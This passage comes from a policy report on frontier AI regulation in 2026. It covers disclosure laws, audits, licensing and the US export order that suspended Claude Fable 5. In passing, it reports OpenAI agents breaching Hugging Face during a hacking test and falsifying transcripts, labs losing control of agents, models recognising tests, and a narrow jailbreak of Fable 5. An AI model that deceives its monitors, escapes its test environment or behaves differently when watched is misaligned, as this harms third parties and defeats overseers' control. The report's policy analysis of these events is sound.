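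Sacks's accusation therefore isn't absurd, but there is little evidence for it. Neither he nor Ferguson identified a rule whose advantage to Anthropic is out of proportion to its public benefit. The state laws that Anthropic supported mostly require large developers to publish information and report incidents, which is a weak barrier to entry.

### Anthropic's draft bill and state law

A better case for capture came from safety advocates, who accused Anthropic of trying to weaken regulation. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft borrowed wording from Californian laws, including SB 53. Labs' frameworks had helped shape SB 53, and Anthropic's bill would override parts of it.

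*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill's preemption clause would have overridden state laws on public risk disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. States could still have made laws on subjects such as child safety and civil rights. Anthropic had campaigned for several of the affected laws, including SB 53.

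CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes that in June Anthropic wanted states to keep "full authority to legislate" unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says the draft bill contradicts that position. It does so only if it would not have made a strong federal law, because Anthropic never opposed all preemption of state law. Anthropic said more precisely in June that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework, and that even then the override should be "surgical".

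The draft seems to have failed that test in at least one respect. The June framework asked governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators. Stanciuc reports that the draft had no standards or licences for evaluators and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Such a law would have taken away states' power to require better audits and replaced it with little at the federal level.

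Bullock nevertheless called the bill "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier labs had. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces comments in which Bullock compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. He preferred parts of Anthropic's version, such as its rules on auditors' access to information. But Anthropic's version gave the government almost no power to write detailed rules and a weaker power to stop a model in an emergency.

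Those weaker powers may have an innocent explanation. Bullock points out that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit the powers a hostile president could most easily abuse. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. That concern explains the limits on federal power much better than it explains the limits on the states, whose laws could have provided a check if the federal government misused its authority or did nothing.

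Critics saw commercial motives in Anthropic's bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the company's business interests seemed to have prevailed over its concern for safety. He notes that Anthropic has long justified building frontier models partly by the influence this gives it in Washington, and that this justification becomes much weaker if the company uses its influence to ask for less than lawmakers have already proposed. thezvi suspects that Anthropic was more afraid of enforcement against itself than of a government unable to enforce rules against anyone. He also objects to the timing, because the bill could have passed in the last weeks of a Republican Congress, before a new one more sympathetic to state laws took office.

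Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft was an early version meant for discussion and did not include everything the company wanted. The company admitted that its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He still defended common federal standards for disclosing tests and reporting incidents.

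He argued for preemption partly because some members of Congress won't vote for an AI law unless it limits regulation somewhere, so a bill without preemption might never pass. That argument was more persuasive in October than after Democrats, who have mostly resisted weakening state safeguards, won majorities in Congress in November. He also cited the Atomic Energy Act, under which federal rules on nuclear safety override state rules. But a nuclear plant can't operate without a federal licence, while the draft required no licence even for a model's evaluators.

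Preemption also has benefits. A company that must file similar reports in California, New York and Illinois, each in a different format, spends money without making anyone safer. A federal law could remove the duplication by letting companies file one report for all states, or by setting a minimum standard that states could exceed. Amodei supported such a minimum in his November essay. UA.News reports that he wanted states to keep the right to impose stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for damage even if they had complied with federal law. His position goes further than Cimino's promise in October, since a federal minimum would leave California's stricter rules in force.

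The draft bill comes closer to capture than anything Sacks described. It would have protected Anthropic, its sponsor, from stricter state rules, and lawmakers had already proposed a stronger alternative. But it was at most an attempt at capture, because Congress did not pass the bill and critics forced Anthropic to reconsider within days.

### Influence that the public doesn't see

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that AI regulation is likely to be captured. As UA.News summarises his argument, capture usually happens over years and mostly in private. AI regulation is a subject of loud public debate, and much of the public distrusts the industry.

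The handling of Anthropic's draft partly supports him. The company defended its proposal in public and promised changes four days after Politico published the text. But Anthropic had already shown the draft to congressional offices in private, and the public saw it only because of a leak. If Congress passes a law, much of the remaining work will be even less visible. Officials will have to decide what counts as an adequate test and who qualifies as an evaluator, in meetings that every lab will send experts to and few voters will follow.

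Wei and co-authors (2024) looked at these quieter forms of influence in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, for which they interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. The experts mentioned these channels most often:

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems lawmakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
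| Control of information that policymakers need | 9 |
| The prestige of companies and their leaders | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The numbers show how often experts raised a concern, not how much each channel changed policy. Seventeen interviews are also too few to represent everyone who works on the subject. But the experts worried mostly about weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that gives some goals too much weight. These worries are closer to the complaints about Anthropic's draft than to Sacks's fear of rules that crush start-ups.

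Policy research inside a lab can influence legislation through several of these channels at once. A lab that publishes a framework helps decide which risks a law will cover. It also controls much of the evidence about whether its framework works, as when Anthropic removed details from METR's findings. This can all happen without bad faith. A researcher who sincerely worries about biological weapons will draw attention to that risk, and may give less thought to the harms that would be most expensive for the employer to prevent.

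Lawmakers need to hear from the labs, which know things about their models that nobody else knows. To guard against regulatory capture, lawmakers can pay for their own experts, require companies to disclose the draft laws they circulate, and ask people without a stake in the industry to check the companies' claims. Bullock's analysis of Anthropic's bill shows how useful such people can be, since he identified both the parts that were weaker than the FRONTIER Act and the parts worth keeping.

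## Rules on disclosure, incident reporting and audits

Anthropic could remove much of METR's evidence because no law required the company to publish it. Disclosure laws limit that choice. A lab still decides how to manage its risks, but it has to publish its plan and follow it.

Suppose a lab's framework promises a test for cyber abilities before every release, and the lab skips the test to meet a launch date. If the framework is voluntary, the lab risks only embarrassment, and only if someone finds out. Under a disclosure law, the state can fine the lab, and an employee who reports the breach may have legal protection. Published plans also let insurers ask why one lab tests for a danger that another ignores, and let legislators see which practices are common enough to make compulsory.

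The weak point is that a company facing fines for broken promises has a reason to make vaguer ones.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 has two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is a company that trains a model above the law's computing threshold. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The think tank Brookings says the report includes the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm O'Melveny. They must also publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework has to explain how the company protects unreleased weights, who is responsible for safety and how it responds to incidents.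 Companies can redact trade secrets from what they publish.

The public learns much less about internal use, although the attacks of 2026 all began at this stage, before release. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They do this every three months or at another reasonable interval they choose, according to the Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The California State Assembly analysis records that legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential.

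Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to the public. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. Legislators also exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and with reasonable grounds.

SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing these risks. Legislators dropped contractors from the protection. The law also requires an internal channel for anonymous reports, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who have the power to act. It does not cover conversations with journalists or outside researchers, so it might not have helped the three researchers OpenAI fired in October, whose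 dispute was partly about contact with outside organisations.

### What New York, Illinois and the EU add

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and signed the final version in March 2026. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

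The larger difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to write rules as broad. New York could therefore add detail as the technology changes without passing another law. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office can also accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own. That would spare companies some duplicate paperwork.

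Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because the main developers operate in all three states.

Unlike SB 53, which holds a company to its own plan, the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce the risk itself. They must also test their models adversarially, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from these duties, and that developers have extra time to comply for models that were already on the market in August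 2025. A company that refuses to sign the Code of Practice must show compliance by other means.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Developers of models with systemic risk |
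| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual independent audit | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |

A court case could weaken the American laws. SpaceXAI is challenging a different Californian law, AB 2013, which requires companies to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court could rule broadly enough to undo other AI disclosure laws. Confidential reports to a state agency may be easier to defend in court than compulsory public statements, but they give outsiders less information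 to act on.

### Computing power or company size

Lawmakers can decide who is covered based on the model, usually the computing power used to train it, or on the company's revenue or research spending. SB 53 uses both kinds of criteria for its strictest duties. The AI Act uses criteria based on the model. It presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, although the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

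Each method leads to different mistakes. The table applies thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and $1 billion a year in research budget to four invented cases.

| Case | Computing threshold | Company threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up trains a small biology model that can design dangerous viruses | Missed | Missed |
| A leading lab trains the same small model | Missed | Covered |
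| A start-up trains one very large general-purpose model | Covered | Missed |
| A retailer spends $2 billion a year on AI that recommends products | Missed | Covered |

Neither threshold covers the start-up with the dangerous biology model. A law could cover it with a test of what models can do, but someone would have to test a great many small models to find the few dangerous ones. A company threshold would also burden the retailer for no benefit, unless the law exempted firms that don't build general-purpose models.

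Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for the company threshold in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In their view, training compute is becoming a worse guide to danger because developers now get much of a model's ability from methods other than a bigger initial training run. A company that spends heavily on AI research is likely to be working at the frontier whichever method it uses. They suggest annual research spending of around $1 billion as a possible trigger, which is close to one of the tests in Anthropic's later framework.

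They also argue that many risks come from how a company behaves and can't be traced to one finished model. The attack on Hugging Face supports this. OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials, connected them through a package service and let a test continue after an alert. A rule about the company could cover all three decisions, even if the model was an unreleased experiment. But the company threshold is weakest where AI becomes cheaper to build, since a small firm could build a model with dangerous abilities long before it spent $1 billion. Company size is therefore a good basis for rules on security and internal use, but some duties, such as reporting incidents, should also apply to smaller developers of capable models.

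### Fines and revenue

The largest fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. If a new model brought in 1% of that revenue, each day's delay would cost the lab about $1.4 million in sales, so a lab that cared only about money would pay the fine rather than delay the release by a day.

The EU can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the same lab, 3% is $1.5 billion. California would need to prove 1,500 violations at the maximum penalty to reach that total. For a company with revenue of $500 million, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of revenue, which would be a small but noticeable cost.

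The size of a fine matters less if an investigation damages the lab's reputation or leads to lawsuits. Customers and investors may care more about a finding that a company lied about safety than about the fine itself. But the state must first be willing to make such a finding, and there is little enforcement history so far to judge this by.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had treated a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High risk in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

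OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. But it called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

OpenAI may well have meant what it now says it meant. But it published the clarification in the safety report that came out with the model, when it had a product to launch. SB 53 allows a company to change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so OpenAI could have fixed the wording before the release, as the Midas Project argued it should have.

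The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law, but it had apparently not announced a finding on the complaint by early December. Even this simple kind of rule can be hard to enforce. In this case, a prosecutor would have to prove what an ambiguous company document required, then rely on tests that the company itself considers imperfect.

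### Whether labs had to report the 2026 attacks

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The least serious of these harms is bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. The institute considers it far from clear whether the attack was reportable.

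The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and take place outside a test designed to provoke it. According to METR, OpenAI's agents falsified some transcripts. ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue that the exception for tests did not apply. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the falsified records never reached its monitors, or that the attack did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

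The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside California's rules. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The gap is partly deliberate, because California legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to cases of actual harm.

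Narrow definitions of an incident spare officials many trivial reports, but they can also exclude near misses, which are often the most useful to report. An attack that injures nobody can reveal the same weakness as one that injures people, while there is still time to fix it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack voluntarily, but a less open company might not have.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require labs to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would help labs detect such attacks, but the state would not reliably learn of them unless legislators also widened the definition of a reportable incident.

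### California sues OpenAI

State officials turned to older laws. State attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI in a letter on 4 August that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of that month, and sued on 16 November.

The first page of Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. He argues that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure, closely monitored environments when it knew its safeguards were insufficient. He also alleges that the company told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

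The suit's allegations remain unproven, and OpenAI denies being secretive. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The spokesperson also said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out for a problem every major lab had found. That is partly fair, since Anthropic's models also breached real systems, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled people.

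Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $200,000. It could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements to customers separately. Either way, the other remedies matter more. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from risky ones.

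The suit uses OpenAI's published safety claims against it. Disclosure laws are meant to make this possible, but California didn't need a new one to do it. SB 53 may help in future cases by giving plaintiffs clearer promises to enforce.

### The EU's first requests

On 29 August 2026, within a month of gaining its new powers, the European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some requests concerned safety and security, while others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. A company that sends incorrect or misleading information risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself, and the Commission is building secure test environments for that purpose.

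The Commission later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the attacks. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to formally investigate both companies, and that the investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

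A legal dispute is likely over whether the AI Act covers models that nobody has put on the market, and some lawyers think it doesn't. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, a lab would have no duties under the Act during a test until the test went wrong. The Commission could then punish a breach, but would have little basis for demanding better isolation beforehand.

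### What an auditor sees, and who pays

Disclosure rules mostly rely on what a company writes about itself. An auditor can check those statements against records the public never sees. An auditor with access to OpenAI's alerts and staff messages could have found the missed warning from June.

Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also sets rules on what the auditor may see and what the company must publish. California State Assembly records show that an early version of SB 53 would also have required annual audits, starting in 2030.

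After leaving OpenAI, Miles Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to develop standards for auditing AI labs, though it does not plan to audit them itself. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems over a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously and use methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them. The lowest level might be enough for a customer choosing a chatbot, but a government relying on a rival country's promise to limit training would need the highest.

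Access does little good if the auditor is afraid that using it will lose them the client. A lab that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that finds too many problems. This problem is worse than usual in frontier AI because few companies are large enough to need an audit, so each would provide a large share of an auditor's income.

Evidence from another industry suggests that who pays auditors affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory hired its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above. In the experimental group, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other engineers rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80%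 less likely to pass a factory falsely, and their factories cut pollution. AI audits involve far more judgment than measuring smoke, so rechecking them would be harder, but a state could still assign the auditors and collect their fees from the labs.

Two Californian bills from 2025 deal with bad auditors in different ways. One version of SB 813 would have the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, which is often called independent verification. Developers with a certificate would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. A verifier could lose its licence if it stopped being independent of the industry, repeatedly ignored its own plan, used obsolete methods or certified a model that then caused serious harm. AB 1405 has a lighter scheme, in which auditors would enrol with the state and the public could report their misconduct.

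The threat of losing a licence would make verifiers careful only if their failures were discovered. A verifier could certify risky models for years before one caused a disaster, and meanwhile the protection from lawsuits would give labs less reason to be careful. Competition among verifiers could also reward the most lenient one, as Charlie Bullock feared with Anthropic's draft bill. Random rechecks by a public body would reduce both problems, because the state could find poor work before anyone was hurt.

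### Evaluators inside the labs

An annual audit can miss what happens between visits. Government examiners have long worked year-round at the largest American banks, with a legal right to see records and question staff. The outside evaluators now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI resemble these examiners in some ways, since they can watch people make decisions and notice when an explanation changes.

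Evaluators embedded in AI labs are in a much weaker position than bank examiners. METR and Apollo Research are private organisations that negotiate agreements with the labs on what they can see and publish. According to Mission Local, METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had responded appropriately to what it knew. A bank could not exclude such a question from an examination. A law could give embedded evaluators a right to records, forbid labs from dismissing them over a finding, and let them report serious concerns directly to a regulator.

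Even examiners with those powers can fail. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Evaluators who spend months in a lab may also come to share its assumptions or hope for a job there. Rotating them between labs and banning them from working for a lab soon after evaluating it would help, although a small field has few experts to spare.

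### What an audit can establish

Auditors can most reliably verify facts that leave records, such as whether a lab ran the tests it promised, kept to Anthropic's 14-day wait or gave only approved staff access to the weights. They can also check whether a published summary matches the full results. These checks would settle several of the disputes of 2026 without anyone having to agree on how dangerous a model is.

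Judging whether a model is safe is much harder, because the auditor depends on the same imperfect tests as the lab. An audit of OpenAI's honeypot tests could confirm that Astra never attacked the targets and that OpenAI reported every run. But if Astra had recognised the traps, the audit could not establish how it would behave elsewhere. And if a test left out techniques a determined attacker would use, the auditor could correct for that only by running a better test.

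An auditor who finds such a weakness can still report it. The auditor might usefully conclude that the lab followed its framework but that its tests can't support a claim of low risk. Customers or legislators who saw only a pass could trust the model more than the evidence justified.

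## Government power to stop a release

An auditor who finds a serious danger can report it, but the model stays on sale unless someone has the power to stop it. As of December 2026, Congress had not created such a power specifically for frontier models. When the US government wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export controls, which exist mainly to keep weapons and sensitive technology out of foreign hands.

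### Licence, block or recall

A government can require a licence before release, block a release when it has evidence of danger, or recall a model already on the market. These approaches differ mainly in who has to prove what, and by when.

| | Licence | Block | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove something | The developer | The government | The government |
| What they must prove | The model meets a safety standard | The model poses a danger named in the law | The released model has caused such harm or is likely to |
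| By when | Before release | Before release, or soon after a temporary order | Whenever the evidence appears |
| If the evidence is unclear | The model stays off the market | The developer can release it | The model stays on the market |

Evidence in AI is often unclear. In February 2026, Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the company's threshold for automated research. If a licence had required Anthropic to rule this out with confidence, it might have had to hold the model back. Under a blocking power, the government would have had to prove that the model had crossed the threshold, which would probably have been just as hard.

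A blocking power also depends on advance notice. If a lab can launch a model without telling the government first, officials will learn about it on release day and can only recall it. By the time they do, other companies may have built products on it, so a recall does more damage than blocking the release would have.

A licence avoids that problem but makes the lab wait for the regulator. Labs release models every few months, so a six-month review could last longer than a model's time at the frontier. Lawmakers could give the regulator a deadline of, say, 60 days, but they would have to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. If the lab may then release the model, the licence works much like a blocking power.

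### Licensing and the comparison with aircraft

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, discussed licences for deploying and for developing AI models. Under a deployment licence, as with drug approval, a company would have to show that it had met safety standards before releasing a model widely. A development licence would apply earlier and might require the company to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

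They argued for starting before release because thieves can steal an unreleased model, and labs often use new models internally or give them to testers first. Some models may never go on sale, because the lab uses them to invent products to sell instead.

Anderljung and colleagues compare a development licence to the American rules for experimental aircraft. Anyone testing one needs a special certificate and must accept restrictions on its operation, because research flights are themselves dangerous. Similarly, people who keep certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules and submit to inspections. The attack on Hugging Face supports the comparison with research flights, since it came from a test that mostly involved an unreleased model.

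A certificate would prove less about an AI model than it does about an aircraft. Engineers have well-established ways to measure whether a wing will hold. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that tests for dangerous AI abilities were still at an early stage and relied heavily on the testers' judgment. Unlike an aircraft, a model may also recognise a test and behave better during it.

AI models also differ from aircraft in that users can make them more capable after release by prompting them cleverly, connecting them to other software or retraining them. A certificate may therefore describe a weaker system than the one people end up using. Aviation regulators worry mostly about machines that fail, but a model that helps someone make a weapon may be working properly, so its safety depends partly on who uses it.

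For these reasons, a licence for a model would have to be narrower and more temporary than one for an aircraft. A regulator could certify that specified safeguards had withstood specified attacks, but it couldn't truthfully certify that the model was safe in general. It could also require a new review when the lab changed the model or someone found a new way to misuse it.

Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI, where weaker rules seemed inadequate, and warned that it could overburden the models of 2023. They also wanted better safety standards and expert regulators first, because a regulator that knows less than the companies may come to depend on them. The danger is easier to demonstrate now that OpenAI has rated one of its own models Critical for cyberattack. But tests for such dangers still lack agreed methods, as Khan pointed out in 2026, so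 a licensing body created today would have to rely on disputed evidence.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed something close to a licence. Their bill would create an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers above a computing threshold would have to comply with the programme before releasing a model or face steep daily fines. This requirement would be weaker than a licence if developers who submitted to tests could release their models whatever the results.

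### The order of 12 June

In early June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that left the testing of advanced models voluntary. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, thought this was too weak. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that in an essay on 10 June he asked for compulsory tests and wrote that the release of models that didn't meet high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". Two days later, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

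According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. The order required it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The legal basis was export control. American export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, which would explain why the order covered people already in the US. Anthropic's statement mentions "national security authorities" but no statute. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access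 to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the government's use of export controls on frontier models.

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order didn't require a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying. It probably had no reliable way to tell which customers were foreign, since an email address and a credit card don't establish citizenship. Its other models stayed available.

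### The disputed jailbreak

The letter gave no details of the government's security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The jailbreak essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. The company said the government had described the evidence only verbally.

Anthropic calls a jailbreak narrow if it gets a model to help with a few forbidden tasks, and universal if it gets past the model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. It planned to limit the damage by monitoring for attacks, and kept customers' data for 30 days to help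 with this.

Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no frontier lab could release anything, because every model has such weaknesses.

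That would be true of a rule against all jailbreaks, but a regulator could instead ask how much harm a particular jailbreak makes possible. A demonstration on simple flaws also doesn't show the most the technique could achieve. Anthropic had a strong incentive to describe the problem as minor, and the government published no technical case that could be used to check the company's account.

### How the restrictions ended

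On 26 June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to CNA.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. He did not mention in the statement any conditions or any flaw that Anthropic had fixed. The company may have strengthened its safeguards, officials may have decided that the jailbreak was less serious than they had feared, or the two sides may have reached some other agreement.

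OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without a public order, and first gave access only to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers."

Altman's objection concerns a risk that ordinary safety testing doesn't create. If a regulator chooses which of a lab's customers can use a model, instead of approving or rejecting it for all of them, it can favour a bank over its competitor, or a company with friends in government over one without. Limited access can still be useful, as when Anthropic gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, but the public needs to know how the government chooses who gets it.

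### What the June order proved

The order showed that the US government can get a widely used model off the market within hours, at least when the developer is American, runs the model on servers it controls, and chooses to obey, but it is much less clear that the government stopped the right model.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, other companies offered the same abilities throughout. The jailbreak concerned Fable 5, but the order also covered Mythos 5. An American criminal could have used the technique as easily as a foreign one, yet the order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. The focus on foreigners makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about hostile governments, but the letter did not explain the choice.

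The shutdown also cut off hundreds of millions of people, including security teams, from a model Anthropic had already deployed. If the jailbreak was serious, 18 days of disruption may have been justified. But without the government's evidence, outsiders can't compare the harm the shutdown may have prevented with the disruption it caused.

A court ruling in a separate dispute adds to the doubts about the government's reasons. In August, a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic by labelling it a "supply chain risk", according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Anthropic had insisted on safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The ruling did not concern the export order, which came from a different department, so it doesn't prove that the order was also retaliation. But it is a good reason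 not to take the government's explanation on trust, especially when the government has explained so little.

Anthropic repeated in its statement that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. The US government had helped test Fable 5 before release, but this gave the company no formal approval to rely on when officials changed their minds. A licensing law might have reduced this problem.

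### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Two proposals from 2026, Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and Anthropic's leaked draft bill, would replace this improvised power with a legal process. Business Today describes the leaked draft based on Politico's report.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
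| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| When a court is involved | Usually after the model has stopped | Before the model stops |
| Penalty for defying an order | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to 10 years in prison if wilful | No figure reported |
| Position in December 2026 | In committee, with Trahan rewriting it | A draft that Anthropic had promised to revise |

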